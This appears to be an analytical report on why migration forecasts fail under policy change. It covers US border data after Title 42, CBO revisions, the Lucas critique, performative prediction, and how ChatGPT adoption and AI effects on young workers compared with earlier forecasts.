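The share of the fall that hurrying could explain depends on what level of encounters was normal. If it was 5,200 a day, the first 11 days of May had about 42,000 extra encounters and the other 20 days had 34,000 too few, so people who travelled earlier than planned could account for the whole shortfall. If it was April's average of 6,100, the excess was about 31,000 and the shortfall 52,000, so they could account for at most three fifths. Crossings often rise in spring, which favours the higher baseline, but April's average may already include some of the rush. The calculation also counts each encounter as a different person.

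DHS credited the drop to its own policies, citing "stiffer consequences for unlawful entry" and more legal routes, CNN (2023) reported. Some people did switch to the app. *June Startling Stats* (2023), a sheet from the Republican majority of the House Committee on Homeland Security, gives 38,000 arrivals with appointments in June, or about 1,270 a day. That is less than a quarter of the drop in illegal crossings, which was nearly 5,500 a day. The app was already in use before 11 May, so the increase in appointments explains even less of it.

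The effect of the penalties is harder to assess. People expelled under Title 42 could try again at little legal risk, and the department accepts that the order increased repeat attempts. People removed under Title 8 can be banned from returning. Encounters could therefore fall even if the number of people trying to cross stayed the same. But repeat attempts were rare among migrants from beyond Mexico and northern Central America, who by then made up about half of all encounters.

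Mexico promised on 2 May to keep taking back migrants of the four nationalities after Title 42 ended. Because this continued an existing arrangement, it may explain why their numbers stayed low, but it poorly explains why the total fell within days. Mexican police may also have stopped more people before they reached the border. Weekly counts of apprehensions by Mexico would help test that, and the department already used such data in its model.

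The remaining explanation is that people waited to see how officials would apply the new rule. WOLA describes the sharp drop as occurring amid this uncertainty. Hurrying or waiting would cause a temporary fall, while an effective restriction would cause a lasting one. Three weeks of data were not enough to tell whether the fall would last.

### The record of December 2023

The immediate surge that some had predicted did not appear in the early numbers. Roll Call's *Homeland Security reports fewer encounters at US-Mexico border* (2023) noted that encounters had fallen "so far", although lawmakers had warned of a rise. The administration presented the fall as a success, but one of its officials, Blas Nuñez-Neto, told reporters on 15 May that it was "still early" and that smugglers would look for ways to exploit the change, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

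Crossings then rose again. Encounters of all kinds, including those at ports of entry, averaged about 4,800 a day in June 2023. In December they reached a record 301,983, or 9,700 a day, according to OPB's *Encounters at the US border drop 9% in May* (2024). The asylum rule was in force throughout. Crossings might have been higher without it, but it did not keep them at the level of late May.

The department's planning figure of 11,000 was more than twice the June average but only 13% above the average for December, the worst month on record. The middle figure from 2022, 12,000, was also higher than December's average, and 18,000 was nearly twice that average.

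Before Title 42 ended, WOLA forecast that a "large, long-term increase" was unlikely. This looked wrong in December 2023, but crossings then fell for five months. In May 2024 the Border Patrol made 117,900 arrests, 30% fewer than in the month Title 42 ended. Someone judging the effect of ending Title 42 would have reached different conclusions after three weeks, seven months and a year.

### The restriction of June 2024

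In early June 2024 President Biden suspended the entry of most people who crossed the southern border without permission, and a new rule made them ineligible for asylum with few exceptions. The restriction took effect the day after he announced it, so migrants had little time to rush across before it began.

Seven weeks later the Border Patrol was recording fewer than 1,800 encounters a day, down 55%, according to The White House's *President Biden's Presidential Proclamation and Joint DHS-DOJ Interim Final Rule Cut Encounters*. That figure overstates the restriction's effect, because arrests were already falling, by 9% between April and May. If they had kept falling at that rate, they would have averaged about 3,100 a day in July. The actual level was more than 40% below that. Mexico had also stepped up its enforcement that year, which probably explains part of the earlier decline and may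 have contributed to the later one.

This drop lasted, unlike the one in May 2023. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares budget forecasts for Congress, tracks how many people officials release into the country after stopping them between ports of entry. Its report *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) puts the average at 80,000 a month from January to May 2024 and 20,000 a month from June to December.

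The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did not forecast the change. In January 2024 it projected net immigration of 3.3 million for the year, the same as its estimate for 2023. Its latest estimate for 2024 is 2.3 million, so the projection was 43% too high. The CBO had aimed for the middle of the likely range "without new legislation" (*The Demographic Outlook*, 2024). Biden acted without new legislation, so the forecast can fairly be counted as a miss.

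### The restrictions of January 2025

President Trump went further on taking office in January 2025. He suspended all entries at the southern border, including by people seeking asylum, and ended appointments through the app and the parole programmes for the four nationalities. Asylum seekers again had to wait outside the country. On 13 January, a week before the inauguration, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) had projected net immigration of 2.0 million for 2025. Its latest estimate for that year is 410,000.

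Releases between ports of entry fell from about 7,000 in January to 1,000 a month from March to August. Releases at official crossings fell from about 30,000 in January to 2,000 a month.

Known crossings by people who evaded officials also fell, from about 22,000 a month in 2024 to 2,500 a month between February and June 2025, even though closing legal routes could have pushed more people to cross unseen. In the 2024 fiscal year, people had made about 45,000 appointments a month through the app, and another 24,000 a month had entered under the parole programmes. CBO adds 15% for undetected crossings. That figure is partly guesswork, but undetected crossings would have had to grow enormously to offset the decline.

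After the November 2024 election, migrants had 11 weeks' notice that a stricter president would take office. Releases between ports of entry show no obvious rush to cross before then, but a seven-month average could hide a brief one, and releases only partly reflect how many people tried to cross.

The effect on departures is much less certain. CBO assumes that stricter enforcement makes people without permanent legal status *less* likely to leave voluntarily, because they would find it harder to come back. It therefore cut its expected departure rates by a quarter and estimated that 400,000 left in 2025. At the old rates, about 530,000 would have left, and total net immigration would have been about 280,000 instead of 410,000. The assumption is based on studies of earlier enforcement, and enforcement on the current scale could have the opposite effect.

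### Four years of changing estimates

CBO's estimates cover all net immigration, including people who come on ordinary visas. The table gives them in millions, by date of publication. The January 2023 figures are calculated from revisions in the 2024 outlook, and the September 2025 figures from revisions in the 2026 outlook. For January 2025, the table shows only the years that were still ahead at the time.

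| Published | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 15 November 2023 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| January 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 13 January 2025 | – | – | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 September 2025 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 January 2026 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Most of the first revision came from better data. In *The Demographic Outlook* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used information up to September 2022 and expected a return to normal after the pandemic. In November 2023, Topoleski told Congress in *CBO's Demographic Projections* that officials were stopping and releasing more people, and that more people were entering without meeting an official. CBO also raised its estimate for 2022, a year already over, from about 1.2 million to 2.6 million.

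CBO had started from a level 1.4 million too low. If it had added the same small increase to the correct figure for 2022, it would have forecast 2.8 million for 2023, and the error against the latest estimate would have been 0.7 million instead of 2.1 million. Two thirds of the error therefore came from not knowing the current flow. Data and policy can't be fully separated here, though, because the data reflected decisions to release people.

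The estimate for 2024 fell by 1.0 million from its peak, and the two causes contributed about equally. Half of the fall came between September 2025 and January 2026, mainly because new information showed that fewer people had entered without meeting an official. The other half roughly matches the expected effect of the June restriction, since 60,000 fewer releases a month for seven months comes to 420,000, although some of those people might have stopped coming anyway.

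Since January 2025, CBO has cut its immigration forecasts by 1.6 million people for 2025 and 1.0 million for 2026. Policy explains nearly all of these cuts, which CBO attributes mainly to the administration's actions and, to a lesser extent, to a law Congress passed in July 2025. CBO had already cut its forecasts for the same two years by 0.6 million and 0.2 million after the June 2024 restriction.

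About two thirds of CBO's latest estimate for 2025 rests on an assumption. CBO estimates that 380,000 people joined the group without permanent legal status or an ordinary temporary visa that year. About 260,000 of them had overstayed a temporary visa, a number CBO got by assuming that overstays had not changed from 2024. The 2026 figure is still a forecast.

Government statisticians have also disagreed about past immigration. The Census Bureau estimates net immigration of 4.4 million from April 2020 to July 2023. CBO's figures for 2020 to 2023 add up to 8.6 million, or about 6.9 million without the second half of 2023. The agencies' estimates for the following year are much closer, after the Census Bureau changed its method.

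The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) correctly projected that the surge would end, with immigration returning to its usual level by 2027. But CBO slides explain that it projected this return "in large part" because the projections were so uncertain. The return was mostly a default assumption for handling that uncertainty, so it could not show when immigration would fall or that it would fall far below its usual level.

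These errors affected the budget forecasts that Congress relies on. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy*, published in July 2024, projected that the surge would bring 8.7 million more people than earlier trends implied between 2021 and 2026 and reduce deficits by $0.9 trillion over the decade to 2034. Based on CBO's latest figures, the number of additional people is about 4.6 million.

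## Why announcing a policy makes a forecast worse

Policy changes caused many of the largest errors in the American forecasts, and they can do this in four ways. People behave differently under new rules, so a model fitted to old data gives the wrong answer. If a government announces a restriction in advance, some people hurry to beat the deadline. Others change their route, destination or legal category. Officials may also react to the forecast itself, which changes the number it was meant to predict.

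### Old data and new rules

Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relationships in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, so it changes the relationships too.

One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms treated every tax change as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end and have a reason to buy while they last. In Lucas's model, the extra equipment that firms want when a credit comes in is proportional to

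1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ the share of equipment that wears out each year. The chance that an existing credit continues next year is p, and the chance that a new one starts when there is none is q. Lucas set r at 14% and δ at 15%. A permanent credit that nobody expected (p = 1, q = 0) then gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after about five (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, or 4.5 times as much. The tax cut is the same size in both cases. Lucas thought the real ratio would be somewhat smaller, because firms cannot install everything within a year.

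In *The Effect of Visas on Migration Processes* (2017), Czaika and de Haas studied migration between 38 countries and about 190 others from 1973 onwards. Where people could travel without a visa, a one-percentage-point fall in the destination's economic growth went with about 1% fewer arrivals and 2% more departures. Where they needed a visa, arrivals hardly responded to growth, and departures responded about half as much as under visa-free travel. Czaika and de Haas suggest that migrants who lose their jobs are less likely to go home if they might not get back in. A model fitted before a country introduced visa requirements would therefore predict too many departures in the next recession.

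Lucas thought short-term forecasting could still work, because forecasters refit their models often and so keep up with gradual changes in behaviour. The EU's four-week asylum forecasting system, for example, refits its model every week. But Lucas warned that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Some policies change behaviour at once, and then even short-term forecasts fail.

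His conclusion also suggests that announcing a policy makes extrapolation worse but may allow a better model. When people understand a policy in advance, he wrote, the old model's forecast is "correctibly incorrect", because a forecaster who knows what people expect can work out how they will respond. If the government acts without warning or pattern, people have to guess what it will do next, and the forecaster has to guess what they expect. The correction works only if the forecaster and the public understand the policy in the same way, and they may not when migrants get their information from smugglers.

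### The rush before a deadline

Suppose 10,000 people a month arrive in a country, and its government announces that it will close the border in three months. Before the closure, 30,000 people come who would otherwise have come in the six months after it. Arrivals double to 20,000 a month, and a model that projects this rate forward predicts 120,000 arrivals in the six months after the closure. But only 60,000 people were going to come in that period, and half of them have already arrived. At most 30,000 more would come, or 5,000 a month, and the closure will probably stop some of them.

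| | Three months before the deadline | Six months after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement and no closure | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Rush; closure stops nobody | 60,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Rush; closure stops half of those left | 60,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| Model's projection | 60,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |

The projection is at least four times too high. The rush can also mislead people who evaluate the policy afterwards. If the closure stops nobody, monthly arrivals still fall by 75%, from 20,000 to 5,000, and the government can present this as a success. But the nine-month total shows that the policy affected only the timing of arrivals.

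During the rush, forecasters cannot tell from arrival figures how many people have brought their journeys forward. The extra 30,000 might never have come without the announcement, in which case another 10,000 a month could still be on their way. A sensible forecast for the months after the deadline would therefore range from near zero to 10,000 a month, at most half the model's projection.

People have rushed to migrate before a policy changed. West Indian migration to Britain surged before Parliament restricted it in 1962, and the rise in crossings before Title 42 ended in May 2023 fits the same pattern. But Czaika and de Haas found no significant rise in arrivals in the two years before a country introduced visas. They suggest that governments rarely announce visa requirements far ahead, so people have no time to react. Their data are also annual, so a rush of a few weeks followed by a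 fall in the same year would not show up. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what people do when they know a deadline is coming.

A government can prevent a rush by giving almost no notice, as the United States did with its June 2024 restriction, but then aid agencies and local authorities get almost no notice either.

### Changing route, destination or category

Hein de Haas had earlier proposed four *substitution effects* that can weaken a restriction, which Czaika and de Haas summarise:

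- *Spatial:* people go to a different country.
- *Categorical:* people use a different legal or illegal channel, such as family migration instead of a work permit.
- *Intertemporal:* people travel at a different time, often before the restriction starts.
- *Reverse flow:* migrants already in the country stay, because they may not be able to return if they leave.

The spatial and categorical effects divert people to other countries and other legal routes. Suppose a restriction reduces asylum applications in one country by 10,000, but 6,000 of those people apply in a neighbouring country and 1,000 come on student visas instead. Only the remaining 3,000 stay at home. The neighbour's forecasters will miss an increase of 6,000 unless they track the first country's policy. Bertoli and Fernández-Huertas Moraga (2018) report that visa policies have very large effects, including on third countries.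 The British forecast of 2003 went wrong partly because Germany kept its labour market closed.

The reverse-flow effect matters most for net migration. Czaika and de Haas compared flows with and without a visa requirement in two ways:

| Difference when a visa is required | Simple comparison | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | −27% | −67% |
| Departures | −17% | −88% |
| Net inflow | −26% | −38% |

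The simple comparison may understate the effect, because governments often impose visas on nationalities whose numbers are rising. To adjust for this, Czaika and de Haas used only the differences in visa policy that they could predict from how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. This assumes that good relations affect migration only through visas, which is doubtful because friendly countries may also trade more, exchange more students and recognise each other's qualifications. The adjusted figures are less reliable than they appear, but they found with both methods that visas reduce departures as well as arrivals.

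A country with 100,000 arrivals and 59,000 departures a year has a net inflow of 41,000. If arrivals fall by 67% and departures by 88%, as in the adjusted figures, it will have 33,000 arrivals and 7,000 departures, a net inflow of 26,000. A forecaster who applied the 67% fall in arrivals to net migration would expect a net inflow of about 14,000.

Arrivals respond faster when a country lifts a visa requirement than when it introduces one. After a country introduced visas, the fall in arrivals took more than five years to become statistically significant and reached about 20% after ten years. When a country dropped the requirement, arrivals rose by almost 30% within three years and then overshot the usual level for visa-free travel. Czaika and de Haas think that relatives abroad help people to keep coming after a restriction, while lifting one lets in people who already wanted to move and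 may fear that the chance will not last.

They checked this against the visa changes of 2002 by comparing the affected pairs of countries with similar pairs where nothing changed. Where governments removed visa requirements, average arrivals roughly doubled, compared with a 40% rise in the comparison group, so arrivals were about 41% higher than they would otherwise have been. Where governments introduced visa requirements, arrivals rose by 46%, compared with 67% in the comparison group, so they were about 13% lower than they would otherwise have been.

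Czaika and de Haas report the second effect as a loss of 147 arrivals per pair of countries. This would mean that, without visas, arrivals would have nearly quadrupled from their earlier average of 62. Percentages are the fairer measure because the comparison pairs had about four times as many arrivals to begin with.

### When officials respond to the forecast

Sweden's forecast for 2016 was far too high partly because governments tightened their rules in response to numbers like it. Suppose officials always respond in this way, with stricter measures the higher the published forecast, so that

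outcome = 100,000 − 0.5 × forecast

Suppose 100,000 people would come if officials did nothing, and officials respond to a published forecast F by reducing arrivals by half of F. If the forecaster publishes 100,000, only 50,000 people come. If the forecaster then publishes 50,000, officials do less and 75,000 come. The forecast is correct only if F = 100,000 − 0.5F, so the forecaster would have to publish about 66,667.

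More generally, let the outcome be 100,000 − kF, where F is the forecast and the response factor k is the number of arrivals officials prevent for each additional person in the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 100,000 / (1 + k). Suppose the forecaster doesn't know k and publishes the last outcome as the next forecast. Each new forecast is then k times as far from the self-consistent forecast as the previous one, and on the opposite side. The table starts from a forecast of 60,000, and arrivals in it cannot fall below zero.

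| Response factor | Self-consistent forecast | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66,667 | 60,000; 70,000; 65,000; 67,500; 66,250 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 60,000; 40,000; 60,000; 40,000; 60,000 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | 60,000; 10,000; 85,000; 0; 100,000 |

When k is below one, the errors shrink and the forecasts settle. When k is exactly one, the errors repeat forever, and when k is above one, they grow until they hit the limits. A correct forecast exists in all three cases, so a forecaster who knew that k was 1.5 could publish 40,000 straight away.

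Smaller corrections can also help. If k is 1.5, a forecaster who moves only halfway towards each outcome would revise a forecast of 60,000 to 35,000, then to 41,250 and then to about 39,700. But this takes several rounds under the same policy, and officials who have just seen a forecast miss by 50,000 may not wait that long.

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast can exist, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both proofs used a fixed-point theorem from topology, but the argument is simple when forecasting only one number.

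Suppose arrivals must lie between zero and 100,000, and let R(F) be the number who come when the published forecast is F. Arrivals cannot be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of 100,000. So if R is *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in arrivals, there must be at least one forecast in that range that equals the number of arrivals when it is published, and is therefore correct.

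The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose a government closes the border whenever the forecast is above 50,000, and that 20,000 people come if the border is closed and 80,000 if it is open. Any forecast above 50,000 is then too high, and any other forecast is too low. No published number can be correct, however well the forecaster understands the government and the migrants. If the forecaster always published the last outcome as the next forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 20,000 and 80,000.

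Jumps like this are realistic. An official who follows the cost-loss rule acts only when a probability passes C/L, so if the action reduces arrivals, the outcome jumps at that point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a measured case from Wisconsin, where public schools gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off. Students just below the cut-off were more likely to graduate than those just above it.

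Without jumps, the 1954 proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but it gives no method for finding one, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

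Perdomo has since shown that forecasters who are allowed to randomise can always find predictions that are right on average, even when the response jumps. But they need enough observations. The error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. That may be practical for a school system with thousands of students, but not for border closures that happen once in a decade.

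Being right on average is also a weak standard. Suppose officials always respond to a published probability of 50% with half-measures, and a surge then occurs half the time. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score is 0.25 and the forecast is the same for dangerous and safe months. Perdomo proves that such a forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

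### Models that retrain on their own effects

Many organisations automatically refit their models on data that their earlier predictions have changed. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data that result from its use produces the same model. The forecast of 66,667 is performatively stable.

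They proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. A larger γ means the penalty for errors rises more steeply on either side of the best model, and β limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change. For squared errors γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the same as k < 1 in the migration example. If ε is at or above the limit, refitting can fail to settle.

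The proof assumes that the same model always produces the same response. Migration forecasters can't assume this, because a new government may react quite differently to the same number. A response factor estimated under one government is itself subject to the Lucas critique.

Forecast errors can stay large even when the response is just below the limit. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends the analysis to several organisations whose predictions affect one another, and allows for mistakes in each refit. If each mistake is at most η and the response multiplies the existing error by α, which is below 1, each round, the lasting error is at most η / (1 − α). If η is 5,000 people, the lasting error is at most 10,000 when α is 0.5 and at most 50,000 when α is 0.9.

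A stable model may not be a good one either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one. Refitting picks the model that best fits the data produced under the current model, but does not test whether a different model would have produced outcomes that were easier to predict.

Farina and Perdomo's main result covers strong responses and jumps, where a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. They prove that an organisation can still reach stability by choosing at random among the models that a standard learning method produces over time. In the border example, a forecaster could publish 50,000 half the time and 50,001 the other half. The outcomes would be 80,000 and 20,000. No fixed number would fit them better, but every forecast would miss by about 30,000. Randomising this way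 prevents a runaway cycle of corrections, which is useful for automated systems, but it doesn't give an official a number to plan with.

### Judging a warning that worked

A good warning can look false because it led someone to prevent the event. Suppose a surge has a 60% chance if officials do nothing and a 10% chance if they tighten border controls. Officials tighten controls whenever the published probability is above 30%. A forecaster who publishes 60% will then see a surge after only one warning in ten. The forecaster's average Brier score will be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, even though the forecaster was right about the chance of a surge if officials did nothing.

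Publishing 10% would not solve the problem, because officials would do nothing and surges would follow 60% of the time. No single probability is correct here. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call this the prophet's dilemma in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Their example is Covid-19, where a forecast of many infections can lead to the social distancing that prevents them.

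*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a model retrained after successful prevention can underestimate the risk to people who do not get the same help. If a closed border kept arrivals low despite heavy fighting and aid cuts, a retrained migration model would link those conditions to few arrivals and forecast too few the next time the border was open. To avoid this, forecasters need to include what officials did in the data.

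These difficulties arise when officials use a forecast to change how many people come. If they use it only to add beds and staff, the number of arrivals should stay about the same, and the usual scores still measure the forecast's accuracy.

Forecasters can also use the argument to excuse every false alarm. To use it fairly, they should be able to show that officials acted because of the warning, before the numbers fell, and in a way that could have caused a fall of that size. Their case is stronger if similar places that took no action had a surge. A forecaster who cannot show any of this should count the forecast as wrong.

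### Forecasts that people can still check

One remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each policy. In the example, the forecaster would say "60% if controls stay as they are, 10% if you tighten them". Both numbers are correct whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts make a correct answer possible again if the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen policy and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome. Publishing a migration forecast can break the first condition. If smugglers use the 60% figure to persuade customers that the border is about to close, more people will come under either policy.

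Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because officials choose one policy and nobody sees what would have happened under the other. Ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonesty. In the example, the outcome is easier to predict when controls are tight, so a forecaster who wants a good Brier score has a reason to say the risk without them is 95%. Officials then tighten controls, so nobody can test the 95% forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that a scoring rule can remove this incentive in some settings by basing part of the forecaster's score on how well the official's decision turns out.

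Short horizons also help. Some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only the near future, before new measures would have much effect. The EU's four-week asylum forecasts have the same advantage, but they give little advance warning.

A forecaster can keep people from reacting to a forecast by depositing a dated number with someone trustworthy and revealing it only after the event. Anyone can then score this sealed forecast in the usual way, but nobody can use it as a warning. The European Commission keeps its classified projections from the public but shows them to officials, who can still react to them.

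Sealed forecasts would be most useful alongside public ones. A forecaster could publish a warning that 100,000 people will arrive if policy stays the same, and seal a second forecast that 50,000 will come once officials have responded to the warning. If 50,000 come, the public warning looks less like a false alarm, because the forecaster also predicted the response. One success could be luck, so the forecaster would need to repeat it.

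To measure how strongly people respond to forecasts, researchers need cases in which a forecast changed for reasons unrelated to migration. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes this point about prediction markets, where prices and public opinion usually react to the same news. A spreadsheet error in a migration forecast would be one such case. If an agency accidentally published a figure 20,000 too high, and 10,000 fewer people arrived than would have if it had published the correct figure, the response factor would be 0.5. Researchers would have to estimate how many people would have arrived under the correct forecast, perhaps from similar countries that published no such forecast.

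Fixed cut-offs offer another way to measure the effect of a policy response, because forecasts just above and just below a cut-off describe nearly the same situation but lead to different policies. Migration agencies have few such cases, while schools produce thousands. The agencies could at least keep every published forecast with a record of what officials did in response.

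## Reactions to AI: what was forecast and what happened

Few people have published dated, numerical forecasts of how the public, workers or governments would react to AI, though many have forecast its capabilities. The closest examples are a company's user target, a prediction about jobs that cannot be checked until 2030, and a conference's estimate of how many papers it would receive. Where there was no forecast, comparing the reaction with a trend or a no-change baseline can at least show how surprising it was.

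### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users a year later and more than 800 million by October 2025. Those figures come from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and were recorded during a keynote in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March 2025. CTV News gives 900 million for late February 2026, and The Information reported in late July that the total was approaching 1 billion. In September OpenAI put it at 1.2 billion.

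| Period | Weekly users | Added per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023–March 2025 | 100 to 500 million | 25 million | 10% |
| March–October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 50 million | 8% |
| October 2025–February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 20 million | 2.5% |
| February–July 2026 | 900 million to nearly 1 billion | 20 million | 2% |
| July–September 2026 | Nearly 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 100 million | 9% |

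The monthly rates are approximate because OpenAI announces round numbers. Up to July 2026, they show fast but gradually slowing growth, with no surge after 2023. The apparent jump in the last row may reflect a change in what OpenAI was counting. It described the 1.2 billion as its weekly users "in all", which could include people who use its other products. When it announced passing 1 billion, it said its "models" had reached that many active users, without mentioning ChatGPT or a week. An analyst who treated these figures as one series could mistake a wider definition for a sudden rise in demand, much as Germany's forecast seemed to double in 2015 when the ministry switched from applications to registrations.

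OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion weekly users around the end of 2025. If growth was steady between October and February, ChatGPT had about 860 million then, so the target was roughly 16% too high. But a company may set a target to motivate its staff or impress investors, so missing it is weak evidence that OpenAI forecast badly.

Simple extrapolation did no better. Adding 50 million users a month from October 2025 gives 1.04 billion by late February, 15% too high. Continued growth of 8% a month gives 1.15 billion, 28% too high. The no-change baseline of 800 million was only 11% too low. Both extrapolations were too high because they assumed that the fastest period of growth would continue.

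The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of how much people rely on AI, because someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. When OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users. Its programming tool, Codex, had 2 million weekly users. Subscriptions understate heavy use because some people use the free version heavily, but the gap between users and subscribers is very large.

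Surveys of workplaces show a similar difference between trying AI and benefiting much from it. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada used generative AI for their job at least once in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Of those firms, 31% had already seen productivity gains, which is about 21% of all the firms surveyed. Firms most often named a lack of uses for AI as the main obstacle to using it more (38% of firms).

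A forecast that two thirds of firms would use AI by 2026 would have been correct for France, but anyone who used it to predict productivity could still have been badly wrong.

### Young workers and the predictions of job loss

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this as an example of the concern about young workers. The warning is more specific than most such statements because it includes a number and a rough deadline, but it gives no probability, and the five years do not end until May 2030.

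Three studies from 2026 sort jobs by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compare young people in more and less exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release.

| Country and age group | What it measures | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022–June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022–March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
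| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | −6% | −18% |

The American figures come from the records of ADP, a large payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. It is easy to read this as a 19% fall. The calculation is

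1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the economists see no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Firms seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

The gap has widened steadily. It was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A straight-line extrapolation would have given 20% for June 2026, and the actual figure was 19%.

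Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases or leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also find that employment fell in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

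The economists also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data. They report that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but these data don't show how much.

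*Generative AI*, the French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs, together with a survey of firms' use of AI. A language model rated how exposed each occupation was to AI. The team estimates that exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures of young people from permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed jobs and by 6% in the least exposed.

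A large fall in hiring can leave the number of jobs almost unchanged if departures fall too. An occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so it would shrink by only five people a year despite a 28% fall in hiring. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Some of the fall in hiring may result from fewer people leaving, since firms then have fewer positions to fill, but graduates looking for a first job still face fewer openings.

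Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The study used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. The monthly hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace workers. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points to American tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing explanations. Hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

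The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also found that employment had generally grown regardless of exposure to AI. But researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations were having more trouble getting hired. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019.

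These Canadian results can both be true. Suppose employers in an occupation with 1,000 jobs hire 30 people a month from 100 job seekers. If the number of job seekers rises to 150 and hiring stays the same, the hiring rate is still 3%, but the chance of finding a job falls from 30% to 20%. The studies also start from different years, and the central bank's comparison includes changes between 2019 and ChatGPT's release.

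This evidence doesn't settle Amodei's prediction. The number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs would have to fall more than three times as fast as it has so far to reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030. The prediction looks too high if the trend continues, but AI is improving quickly and the trend may not continue. The French data end in March 2026, the American data in June and the Canadian data in August, so none of them cover employers' responses to the models released in the autumn.

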